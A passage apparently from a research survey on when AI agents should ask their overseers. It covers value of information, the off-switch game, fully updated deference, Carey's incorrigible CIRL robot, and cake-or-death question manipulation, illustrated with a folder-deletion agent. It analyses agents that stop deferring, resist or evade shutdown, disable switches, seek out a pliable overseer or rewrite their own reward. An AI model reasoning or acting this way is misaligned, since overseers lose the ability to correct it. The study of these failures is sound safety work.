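Several economic models avoid the problem by measuring information as the number of observations with normally distributed (bell-curve) errors, but Chade and Schlee found that this does not always work. In one of their examples, each observation is worth more than the last, without limit. They conclude that increasing returns are difficult to rule out in any general model.

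Whitmeyer argues that whether a small amount of information has value depends on how one measures information. He measures it by how far it is expected to move the decision maker's beliefs, for instance by the expected fall in entropy, and assumes that the decision maker receives the most useful information of each amount. The value of information is then concave in its amount, and even a little is worth something. A small amount gives the decision maker a small chance of a decisive answer instead of a faint hint that is certain to arrive. If the decision maker instead receives the least useful information of each amount, the first small amounts are almost always worthless.

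The agent can choose what to ask its colleagues, though not how accurate they are. "Do you think this folder can go?" always gets a weak opinion. "Did the overseer ever tell you to delete it?" will usually get a "no", but an occasional "yes" could be enough to act on. The second question may well be better for an agent far from its break-even point.

### Answers that carry over

An agent can also ask too little because it counts an answer's benefit for only one decision. At $p = 0.99$, a correct answer about a folder is worth 1.0, but the agent loses 2 by asking, so it deletes the folder without asking. Now suppose the drive has twenty similar folders, such as exports from an old program, and the overseer wants either all of them gone or none of them. One answer settles all twenty, so it is worth 20, and the agent still loses only 2 by asking. Even if the answer settled only three folders,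 it would be worth 3, which is more than the loss from asking.

An agent using EMG would not make this mistake if its plan covered all twenty folders, because EMG counts the effect of an answer on every later action. An agent makes the mistake when it treats each folder as a separate problem, as it does if it recalculates the value of asking before each action.

The agent has to judge which folders are alike. At $p = 0.99$, wrongly applying a "delete it" answer to another folder changes nothing, because the agent would have deleted that folder anyway, and wrongly applying a "keep it" answer forgoes a gain of 10. At $p = 0.5$, wrongly applying a "delete it" answer can lose 100.

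### Paying to see the reward

In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that can use the answers it gets for thousands of later decisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called the reward after each action and learns to choose actions that earn more of it. In active reinforcement learning, the agent earns the reward either way but sees it only if it incurs a query cost. This setup fits an agent whose work a human overseer has to evaluate by hand.

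The simplest case is a multi-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown average rewards. Greedy agents, which estimate the value of each observation separately, stop requesting observations too early. A single observation rarely changes which option looks best, so the agent estimates its value as close to zero. The same problem arose with the two colleagues, but it is more harmful here because the agent may repeat a wrong choice for the rest of the run.

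A query cost for observing rewards also slows learning, whatever algorithm the agent uses. Regret is how much an agent loses compared with always choosing the best option. In a bandit with $n$ rounds, the worst-case regret of a good algorithm grows in proportion to $n^{1/2}$ if observations are free and $n^{2/3}$ if they have a query cost. For a million rounds, these are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The difference comes from options that are nearly equal. Trying the slightly worse one loses very little reward, but the agent incurs the full query cost for every observation it uses to tell them apart.

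An agent that doesn't query learns nothing, so it enters the next round with the same information and fewer rounds left to benefit from a query. If querying wasn't worthwhile before, it is even less worthwhile now. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the best strategy in a bandit is to query for a number of rounds at the start and then stop for good. The exact number can be found in principle, but the time required makes this "completely prohibitive in practice".

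They propose an approximation called the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates $\hat m$, the number of queries in a row that it would take for the second-best option to look as good as the best. It also estimates $\hat R$, the regret it should expect if it committed to its current choice for all the remaining rounds. It pays for another observation only if

$$c\,\hat m < \alpha \hat R,$$

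where the designer sets $\alpha$. Comparing the cost of changing the agent's mind with what a change could be worth avoids the greedy mistake of asking whether one observation is enough.

In the example with the colleagues, it takes two opinions to change the agent's mind, and leaving the folder has an expected regret of 5. Under the same heuristic with $\alpha = 1$, the agent therefore asks whenever a question costs less than 2.5. This threshold is too high, because the heuristic ignores the chance that the colleagues won't change the agent's mind. Asking is worthwhile only below 0.8. Setting $\alpha = 0.32$ gives the right threshold here, but other cases would need other values. In simulations with 10,000 rounds, the heuristic never quite beat the best competing method, but it was more consistent across low and high query costs.

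Krueger and colleagues also considered tasks in which each action affects what the agent can do next. Some situations in these tasks are not worth asking about, even if the agent knows nothing about their rewards. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so learning how good that position is cannot help a player choose a move. Similarly, if every way of tidying the drive begins by listing its contents, an agent that is going to tidy it anyway has no reason to ask how the overseer feels about the listing.

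One test used a long corridor that split in two at the end, so that only the last two places were worth asking about. Methods that estimated the value of information for each place did better there than methods that queried every place equally often. In a chain with a reward only at the far end, the methods that estimated value earned more reward but lost so much to query penalties that they did worse overall. Never querying did surprisingly well in the chain when the penalties were large. The researchers describe these experiments as limited, and the results don't establish that any one method is best.

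### Asking now or later

The myopic rule compares asking now with never asking, but an agent can often wait. In the tree, the most valuable question at the start concerns a fork that the agent may never reach. If it makes its first move before asking, it can ask about the fork in front of it. Cohn and colleagues tested a heuristic in which the agent waits to ask until some possible reply would change its next action. On the grid, this raised the value from 0.715 to 0.869 for a question about where actions lead. It made no difference for questions about rewards, which help the agent plan its route before it sets out.

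Ignoring the future can also make an agent ask too much. In another test, the agent in the tree asked its own question and was then given the answer to a random one. EMG had estimated that the agent's question was worth 0.0212, but the question added only 0.0164 when one extra answer followed and 0.0121 when two did. This doesn't contradict the proof by Hay and colleagues, which assumes that the agent learns only by asking. That assumption fails for agents that will see more files, error messages or corrections as they work, so a myopic rule may overvalue their early questions.

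Waiting to ask is also risky, because an agent's early steps can commit it to a wrong interpretation. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this by removing a piece of information from task instructions and supplying it after the agent had completed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. They ran language-model agents more than 6,000 times on 84 tasks with incomplete instructions. The table gives the results for one set of tasks that required software tools. Each figure is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

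| When the information arrived | Goal missing (what to produce) | Input missing (which data to use) |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Information about the goal was very valuable early on but had lost about three quarters of its value by the 30% mark. Information about the input was less valuable to begin with and lost its value more gradually. Very late information about the input seems to have done harm. An agent that ignored unhelpful replies could not be harmed this way. Some of these groups contained few tasks, so small differences may be due to chance.

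The heuristic that Cohn and colleagues tested, which is to wait to ask until a reply would change the agent's next action, fits this pattern quite well. An agent following it will ask at once what the overseer wants produced, because the answer affects almost every action. It can leave a question about a data source until it is about to use the data.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the test shows that query rate alone doesn't measure how well a model asks, because GPT-5.2 asked often but usually too late for an answer about the goal to help much.

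### When looking one step ahead is enough

Myopic choices work best when the value of one answer doesn't depend much on the others. Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2017), in *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition*, consider someone who divides a fixed number of observations in each period among several sources with normally distributed errors. The myopic strategy is to choose the observations that most reduce uncertainty about the quantity that matters. It can go wrong if the sources complement each other. For example, one source might give what the overseer wants plus a constant bias, and another might give only that bias. The second source is useless alone but makes the first much more informative.

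They prove that the myopic strategy is optimal from the start if the observations come in large enough batches, or if observing one source never changes how the others compare. If neither condition holds, the best strategy still becomes myopic after a limited time in almost all cases, as long as every source is needed to learn the truth. As observations accumulate, the decision maker learns enough about each bias that the sources stop depending on each other.

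For an agent with an overseer, this is only partly reassuring. With three sources, the batch size that the researchers prove sufficient is always at least 42 observations. Smaller batches may be enough in practice, but the result suits an opinion pollster better than an agent that can ask three questions. It also concerns which source to consult when the number of observations is fixed, not whether to ask at all. And if some sources are redundant, a myopic strategy can settle permanently on one mediocre source even when two others would be better together.

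### Looking further ahead

The simplest remedy for the two-colleague problem is to treat "ask both" as a single question. Cohn et al. mention this option but note that it commits the agent to the second question before it hears the first reply. In the example, the agent would always ask both colleagues, and the plan would break even at 0.6 per question instead of 0.8. The number of combinations also grows quickly, so the approach is practical only for a few questions at a time.

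*Learning to select computations* (2017) uses the fact that the true value of one more piece of information lies between its myopic value and the value of perfect information. For one colleague's opinion at $p = 0.5$, these bounds are 0 and 5. The method learns from experience where to place its estimate between these bounds.

*Light at the End of the Tunnel* (Kamar and Horvitz, 2013) presents a way to look many steps ahead without examining every branch. It was tested on Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies from images. For each galaxy, the system chose between paying for another volunteer's vote and giving its final answer. Its prediction was right 88% of the time without any votes and about 98% of the time with all of them. But no single vote could change the prediction, so methods that looked only one vote ahead never asked for any.

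Their algorithm, MC-VOI, works as follows:

1. It simulates a complete series of votes for the galaxy, using a model of how volunteers vote.
2. At the end of the series, when the evidence is strongest, it draws a "true" classification from the system's final beliefs.
3. It goes back through the series and calculates what the system would have earned by stopping at each point.
4. It repeats this many times and averages the results to estimate whether asking or stopping is better now.

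A single simulation tests every possible stopping point in that series, which saves much computation. When votes were very cheap, MC-VOI was as accurate as collecting every vote but used only 54% of them. Methods that looked 11 or 16 votes ahead still stopped too early on many galaxies, and looking 16 ahead took about four times as long as MC-VOI.

Galaxy Zoo is a favourable case for this approach. The researchers could learn how people vote from the 34 million votes its volunteers had cast, and each new vote came from a different person. An agent with a new overseer has far less data. It would also often ask the same person again, and that person is likely to repeat any mistake they made the first time.

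Language-model agents have also started to plan several questions ahead. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) searches a tree of possible questions for the sequence that maximizes information gain. The language model proposes questions that split the remaining possibilities into roughly equal groups. Using information gain avoids the problem in the colleagues example, because one opinion at $p = 0.5$ yields 0.28 bits even though its myopic value is 0. But like other methods based on information gain, this one doesn't account for the stakes. The agents of Dong and Nguyen-Hien and their colleagues do, but they look only one question ahead.

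## When the agent has nothing left to learn from asking

Looking further ahead makes an agent ask more questions, but it still stops when no answer would help enough to justify asking. This is useful for routine work, and Plaut and colleagues prove that their agent asks less and less over time. It is a drawback when a question also gives the overseer a chance to stop the agent, because an agent that asks only to learn will no longer provide that chance once it thinks it knows enough.

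### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot has a reason to let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human, but only the human knows $U$. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

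A rational human stops the robot only if $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ on average. If the robot doesn't wait, the best it can expect is the larger of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0. Its incentive to let the human decide is therefore

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

This is the value of information for a correct answer. With the folder's payoffs, where $U$ is either 10 or −100, it gives the same figures as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out the parallel with the theorem that free information cannot hurt on average. $\Delta$ is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. So a robot that is unsure what the human wants has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even if it is fairly confident that the action is good.

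However, the incentive to ask can be very small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which an assistant called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60, booking at once has an expected value of 10 and asking first has an expected value of 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once has an expected value of 40 and asking first 40.5. The game assumes that asking does not itself reduce the value. If asking reduced it by 1, Rob would ask in the first case and book without asking in the second.

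As the agent learns, its incentive to ask shrinks much faster than its uncertainty. Suppose its beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve centred on 5. With a standard deviation of 10, $\Delta$ is about 2.0. Halving the standard deviation reduces $\Delta$ to 0.42, and halving it again reduces $\Delta$ to 0.02.

If the human can make mistakes, waiting may be worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch. A robot that is certain of $U$ should defer only to a human who never errs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly proves that deferring to a fallible human is never the best choice for an agent that is certain of what the human wants.

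Designers could try to preserve the incentive by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. This works in the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, but it makes the robot less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. On the shared drive, an agent that stayed at $p = 0.9$ whatever it learned would ask about every folder.

### Fully updated deference

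Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that deference based on uncertainty will not last. His name for the difficulty is the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell. The argument has five steps:

1. The agent defers because the overseer knows something about the goal that the agent doesn't. This is also how Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain their result.
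2. The agent can find this out for itself. Yudkowsky expects it to "extract all the tangled info from the humans" by observing them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot has only one source of information, the human's decision about the switch. With other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.
3. At some point, further inquiry is no longer worthwhile. Yudkowsky describes this as the point where "information value has dropped below cost of information", which is the stopping condition of the value-of-information rule.
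4. From then on the agent acts on its own conclusions. Yudkowsky adds that an agent able to foresee this has a reason to resist being switched off now.
5. All this happens even if the conclusions are wrong. If the agent's method of learning from people is faulty, more evidence makes it more confident without correcting the fault.

An example from the same article shows why an agent might resist before it has finished learning. The agent assigns equal probability to people wanting blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the off switch, which rules out blue. If the agent now guesses between the other two, it can expect half of the best possible result. If people would achieve 60% of that result without the agent, by the agent's own standard, being switched off is better than guessing. But the agent could do better than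 either by staying on, finding out whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples, and making those.

Russell replies that people might also object to the agent's continuing to observe, for instance because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the agent is sure they wouldn't object, it has a reason to ask whether it should keep observing. This reply holds only as long as the agent would learn something from an objection.

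An agent that is confident enough may learn too little from an objection to change its plan. Suppose it assigns probability $p = 0.999$ to the overseer wanting a folder gone, and thinks the overseer gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. If it asks and hears "keep it", $p$ falls to 0.953. That is still above the break-even point of 0.91, so the agent deletes the folder despite the objection, and the answer has no value to it.

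Neth uses the hotel example to distinguish deferring from learning. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is binding. If Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 and Alice's reply is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book immediately than to defer to her. If Rob can listen and then decide for himself, listening does no harm on average, but at an error rate of 2% he would book the hotel even if Alice refused. The theorem about free information therefore gives an agent a reason to listen to the overseer, but not always to obey.

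### Whether the agent can learn all that the overseer knows

Watching people often leaves the agent uncertain about what they want. An overseer who never opens a folder may want it deleted or may be keeping it as a record. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves more generally that if every action that suits the person's true goal would also suit some other goal, seeing the person take such an action leaves the agent's probability for the true goal below 1, even if the person makes no mistakes. The agent can then still gain something by asking directly.

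But the agent also gains nothing from asking if no reply would settle the matter. Yudkowsky points out that an agent stops inquiring when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still far from certain. If $p = 0.95$ and no further evidence is available, the agent deletes the folder.

The overseer may also know facts about the world that the agent lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot could know exactly what a human values and still choose an action the human knows would be disastrous. In the shared-drive example, the overseer may have heard this morning that an audit is coming. Because overseers keep learning new facts, the agent can have a reason to ask even after it has learned their preferences, provided it realizes that it may be missing something.

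*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to cases where the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. It proves that if the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, the two can do as well as possible without the AI ever waiting for the human. This theorem formalizes the third step of Yudkowsky's argument.

They also showed that an AI sometimes does better not to defer even when a perfectly rational human knows something it doesn't. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the deletion code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

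| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the human should agree only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. The human can say yes or no but can't see which code they are approving. If the AI could tell them, the human could make every decision and the average would rise to 2. With good communication, then, the AI does best to defer every time in this case, though Garber and colleagues found other cases in which limited communication made the AI defer less.

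### When the agent has learned the wrong thing

One answer to the whole argument is that an agent that has learned correctly doesn't need to defer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives this answer a mathematical basis. In its model, a human who sometimes errs gives a robot a series of orders. The robot can follow each order literally, or it can infer what the human values from all the orders so far and act on that. If the robot's model of the human is right, acting on the inference does at least as well on average as following orders literally. Under that assumption, a falling rate of obedience is a sign of success, because the robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human.

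The results change when the robot's model of human preferences is wrong. Milli and colleagues represented those preferences as weights on a list of features, such as speed or safety. A robot with irrelevant extra features on its list was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than one that obeyed every order. When the list lacked some features that mattered, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore err towards a longer list.

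Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely such errors are to survive learning. Russell thinks that an agent which starts with a broad range of hypotheses and updates properly should never become certain of something false. It could become certain of a terrible goal only if it started by giving every acceptable goal a probability of zero. He adds that if its best hypothesis differed from the truth by only 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the benefit, far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky replies that every learning rule anyone can currently state would settle on values far from human ones.

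Neither of them proves his claim in this exchange. Russell's figure also depends on what "0.1% different" means. It holds if the difference measures how much benefit people lose. But an agent's payoffs could be right for 999 folders out of 1,000 and wrong for the one with the tax records, and that one error could outweigh everything else the agent did.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single coding mistake can have this effect. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to serve preferences that only the human knows. In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky action is worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus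 sign instead of the minus sign, in which case the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. It correctly updates its beliefs about $\theta$ from the human's orders, but on its payoffs the risky action is best for both values of $\theta$, so even a correct answer has no value to it. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, the loss of 50 lowers the average payoff by 2.5, which makes the average negative whatever orders the human gives. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats the command as more evidence about $\theta$ and still takes the risky action.

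Carey's robot was uncertain about $\theta$ but had no doubt about the sign, which was wrong. The example assumes this error and gives no estimate of how common such errors are, but it shows that uncertainty protects people only if it covers the thing that is wrong.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way to test for a bad model. The robot obeys every order for an initial period while checking whether its model can account for the orders. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying permanently. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than a robot without the test when the model was missing features, and about as well when it wasn't. Carey objects that some errors would pass the test. Suppose an agent's model treats archiving and deleting as the same action, "clearing" a folder, and the agent always clears by deleting. If the overseer archives every old folder during the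 trial, the agent correctly predicts "clear" each time, passes the test, and then starts deleting old folders.

### Requiring the agent to ask

If an agent's calculation of the benefits can't guarantee that it keeps deferring, its designers could make some deference mandatory. In Carey's example, they could program the robot to obey a shutdown command whatever it believes. The human can then order the safe action first and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This strategy earns 1 when the code is right and 0 when it is faulty, averaging 0.9.

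On the shared drive, the agent at $p = 0.999$ would delete the folder even if the overseer said "keep it", so a rule that requires the agent to ask must also make that answer binding. By the agent's own estimate, such a rule loses about 2.1 per folder: 2 for the query, plus 0.2 for useful deletions that the overseer stops by mistake, minus 0.1 for harmful deletions that the overseer prevents. If only 90% of those folders were really unwanted, the same rule would gain about 7.6 per folder. Where leaving things alone is safe, the small loss is worth accepting in case the agent is overconfident. The rule would be a bad one for the car with the toddler, where stopping at the wrong moment could be as dangerous as driving on. Designers could also reduce the loss by requiring questions only for irreversible actions, or for a random sample of decisions.

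A requirement like this gives the agent a reason to evade it, because the agent expects to do better without it. In another version of Carey's example, the robot can avoid the place where the shutdown command works. The faulty robot does so, and the average payoff is negative again. Rewarding the robot for shutting down also goes wrong, because a large reward leads even a robot without the fault to shut itself down at once. Designers could instead set the reward to exactly what the robot would have expected to get by continuing. In this example, that works if avoiding the place where the command works slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it increases the reward even slightly.

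Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately, so that shutdown still works if the agent's beliefs or payoffs are wrong. The agent must also have no reason to remove or avoid the module, which is harder to achieve. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), nobody has yet worked out how to build an agent that stays indifferent to correction.

A more ambitious idea is to build the doubt into the agent's reasoning. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an agent that lets people correct it because it accepts that its whole formula for learning from them may be wrong. But any doubt an agent can express as a probability becomes part of its calculation, and the agent can then resolve it or average over it like any other. The article concedes that doubt about the whole formula is hard to formalize.

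### Cake or death

In the cases so far, the agent stopped asking because it expected to learn nothing. It may also avoid a question because the likely answer would lower its expected utility. Stuart Armstrong's *Cake, or death!* considers an agent that is equally unsure whether its goal is to make cakes or to cause deaths. Each cake or death is worth 1 if producing it is the right goal. The agent can produce one cake or three deaths, and it can ask its programmer which goal is right without penalty.

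A badly designed agent judges the future by its present mixture of goals. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 1.5. If it asks, it will either make a cake, which it values at 0.5, or cause three deaths, for an average value of 1, so it doesn't ask. The remedy is to judge each outcome by the goal that is correct in that case. Asking is then worth $(1 + 3)/2 = 2$, compared with 1.5 for not asking, so the agent asks.

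Suppose the agent works out that the programmer would say "cake", but its goal changes only when it hears the answer. If it asks, it makes one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly divided between the two goals, so it can cause three deaths and value them at 1.5. It therefore avoids the question to keep the goal that is easier to satisfy.

The agent has no such incentive if its present belief always equals the expected value of its later belief, whatever it does. For every action $a$ and every possible goal $\theta$,

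$$\sum_y p(y \mid a)\, b_{a,y}(\theta) = b(\theta),$$

where $b_{a,y}$ is the agent's belief after taking action $a$ and observing $y$. This is the third step in the proof that free information cannot hurt, extended to every action that could affect what the agent comes to believe. An agent that meets the condition and knows the answer would be "cake" must already believe that cake is right. It then expects a payoff of 1 whether or not it asks, and gains nothing by staying ignorant.

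An agent that doesn't meet the condition can also choose whom to ask. In the *cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, a hundred people called Harry would answer "cake" and one called Gertrude would answer "death". An agent that finds deaths easier to produce has a reason to look for Gertrude. A coding agent whose goal was approval itself would gain by asking when the overseer was tired.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) tests this on a small grid, where an agent can ask its mother or father whether to become a banker or a doctor. The agent gains 10 for reaching the money if banker is the right goal, gains 1 for reaching the stethoscope if doctor is, and loses 0.1 for each step. It adopts the goal given by the first parent it asks. The paper treats the mother's answer as correct.

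| What the agent knew about the answers | What it learned to do | Payoff it counted | True payoff | Best true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother would say banker, father doctor | Walk to the mother to hear what it already knew, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say doctor | Ask neither and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent equally likely to say either | Ask the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

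The agent in the last row met the condition, since each parent was equally likely to give either answer, but it still asked the wrong parent. A chess example in the same paper shows a worse failure. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent earns its reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change this rule so that it earns the reward if the other side wins. The chance that it will want white to win is one half whether or not it changes the rule, so the condition holds, but the agent makes the change because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

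Ruling this out requires the right goal to be a fact that the agent's actions can't change, so that asking only reveals it. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a goal written in an envelope. An agent told "Do what this envelope will say in an hour" has a reason to write the message itself. Telling it "Do what it would have said if we had never switched you on" removes that reason, because the agent's own message is no evidence about what people would have written without it. Agents that used the same method in the grid reached the best true payoffs in the table.

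Such an agent has no reason to avoid or steer a question, but it still stops asking when it expects to learn nothing more. Its designers also have to define the right goal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the agent can almost certainly manipulate that process.

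## What miscalibration does to the rule

An agent that expects to gain nothing from asking may be right, or it may be overconfident, with probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the actual frequencies. It can't find out which by calculating the value of an answer, because that calculation uses the same probabilities.

For a folder that the agent would otherwise delete, the rule values a correct answer at $100(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's own probability that the overseer wants the folder gone. Let $f$ be the share of folders assigned probability $p$ that the overseer actually wants gone. Asking instead of deleting then gains an average of $100(1-f)$ per folder, before subtracting the query cost. An agent that is wrong ten times as often as it thinks therefore undervalues the answer by a factor of ten.

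### Missing questions and needless ones

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.99 that the overseer wants each folder deleted, but the overseer wants only 90% of them deleted. The agent values an answer at 1.0, which is less than the query cost of 2, so it deletes the folders without asking. Deleting earns $110 \times 0.9 - 100 = -1$ per folder on average, while asking first would earn $10 \times 0.9 - 2 = 7$, so the agent loses an average of 8 per folder by not asking.

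The opposite mistake does less damage. If the agent estimates a 90% chance that the overseer wants a folder gone, when the true chance is 99%, it asks and earns 7.9 on average. Deleting without asking would have earned 8.9, so asking loses 1.

The next table gives the average loss per folder, compared with the best choice for an agent that knew the frequency.

| Agent's probability | What it does | $f = 0.10$ | $f = 0.50$ | $f = 0.90$ | $f = 0.99$ |
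|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Leaves the folder | 0 | 3 | 7 | 8.9 |
| 0.50 or 0.90 | Asks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | Deletes the folder | 89 | 48 | 8 | 0 |

A needless question loses at most the query cost if the answer is correct, because the agent then takes the best action for that folder. Failing to ask can lose much more. If the overseer wanted to keep every folder that the agent put at 0.99, each deletion would lose 100, whereas asking would have lost 2. Wrongly leaving a folder alone is less serious here, because it forgoes at most 10.

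An agent can include doubts about its calibration in the calculation. If it gives a one in nine chance that the right figure is 0.90 instead of 0.99, its overall probability falls to 0.98, and asking becomes as good as deleting. But this only helps if the agent has such doubts, and an overconfident agent may be overconfident about its calibration too.

The agent that Dong and colleagues built gets both its probabilities and its simulated replies from one language model. If the model wrongly assigns a high probability to a traveller wanting the cheapest flight, it will also predict that the traveller would say so, and the agent will estimate that asking has little value. A model that changes its probabilities too much after a simulated reply will instead overvalue the question.

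### When the question itself does harm

The limit on the loss from a needless question depends on the answer being correct. Suppose that $p = 0.8$ is accurate and that the overseer approves every deletion they want but stops only 13.6% of the others, like the testers in Anthropic's study. An agent that takes every "yes" as certain expects asking to earn $0.8 \times 10 - 2 = 6$. Before the query cost, it actually earns

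$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 0.864 \times 100 = 8 - 17.28 = -9.28.$$

The agent would have earned 0 by leaving the folder alone. The query cost brings its total loss to 11.28. A "yes" from this overseer should raise $p$ only to 0.82, which is too low to justify deletion. The agent was well calibrated about the folder but not about the overseer. If it keeps treating a "yes" as conclusive, it gains from asking about such folders only when the overseer stops more than 70% of unwanted deletions.

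*CAPTURE* (2026), which concerns agents that remember a user's preferences, includes a theorem for an agent that always acts on the answer it receives, when all mistakes are equally bad and a fixed share of answers is wrong. The agent should ask when its own chance of error exceeds the answer's chance of error plus the ratio of the query cost to the loss from a mistake. For the folder with a backup, where either mistake loses 10, one wrong answer in ten narrows the asking range from 0.2–0.8 to 0.3–0.7. An agent that believed the answers were perfect would ask at 0.75 and lose 0.5 more on average than if it had acted without asking.

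An agent can also misunderstand a correct answer. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm. After each failed attempt to pick up and place an object, a vision-language model had to name the cause or ask a person. A script played the person and gave the true cause 80% of the time. At first, the script's wording closely matched the model's list of possible causes. The researchers then had the script give the same information indirectly, for instance by saying that the arm was straining instead of saying that the object was heavy.

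With the indirect answers, Qwen2.5-VL's final accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.54 and Cosmos3-Nano's from 0.77 to 0.48. Two other models lost much less. The study assigned a penalty of 3 to a question, 1 to a correct repair and 11 to a wrong repair. Under this scoring, asking lowers Cosmos3-Nano's average penalty by about 1 if the person uses the expected words and raises it by more than 1 if they don't, so an agent that asked because it expected those words, but got an indirect answer, would have done better to guess.

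### What calibration guarantees

If the agent's probabilities are calibrated, no other rule based on those probabilities alone can beat the value-of-information rule. The proof is short. Take all the folders for which the agent states probability $s$, and let $f(s)$ be the share of them that the overseer wants gone. A rule that uses only $s$ has no way to tell these folders apart. The average payoff from each option is

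- $110f(s) - 100$ for deleting
- $0$ for leaving
- $10f(s) - 2$ for asking, if the answers are correct.

Such a rule gets the highest possible total over all folders by choosing the largest of these at every value of $s$. The value-of-information rule chooses the largest after replacing $f(s)$ with $s$. Under calibration, $f(s) = s$, so it makes the same choice at every $s$. If the overseer makes mistakes, the agent also needs an accurate estimate of their error rate at each $s$.

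*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) gives a more general result. Forecasts are calibrated if and only if nobody who relies on them alone has any swap regret, whatever decision they face. Swap regret is how much a decision maker could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another. Every miscalibrated forecast therefore harms some possible decision, though perhaps not the one at hand. For example, an agent that states 0.6 when the frequency is 0.7 would ask about the folder at either probability. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) proves that swap regret equals the payoff a decision maker would gain from recalibrating the forecasts. For the folders with a forecast of 0.99 and a frequency of 0.90, that gain is the 8 calculated above.

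Making the agent ask before every deletion can be a wasteful way to reduce wrong deletions. Suppose the agent states a 0.985 probability that the overseer wants each of 100 folders deleted, but the overseer wants only 90 of them deleted. For another 100 folders, it states 0.999, which is accurate. Deleting all 200 earns 889, asking about all of them earns 1,499, and asking only about the first group earns 1,689. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) captures this difference by defining regret so that the replacement action can depend on the forecast, not only on the original action.

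Full calibration is hard to check because it requires the right frequency at every stated probability. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that a weaker condition, decision calibration, is enough for a weaker guarantee. Forecasts only need to be right on average within each group of cases that lead to the same action. Acting on them as if they were fully accurate then gives the best worst-case result of any policy that uses only the forecasts. In the folder example, the three groups to check are the cases where the agent leaves, asks or deletes.

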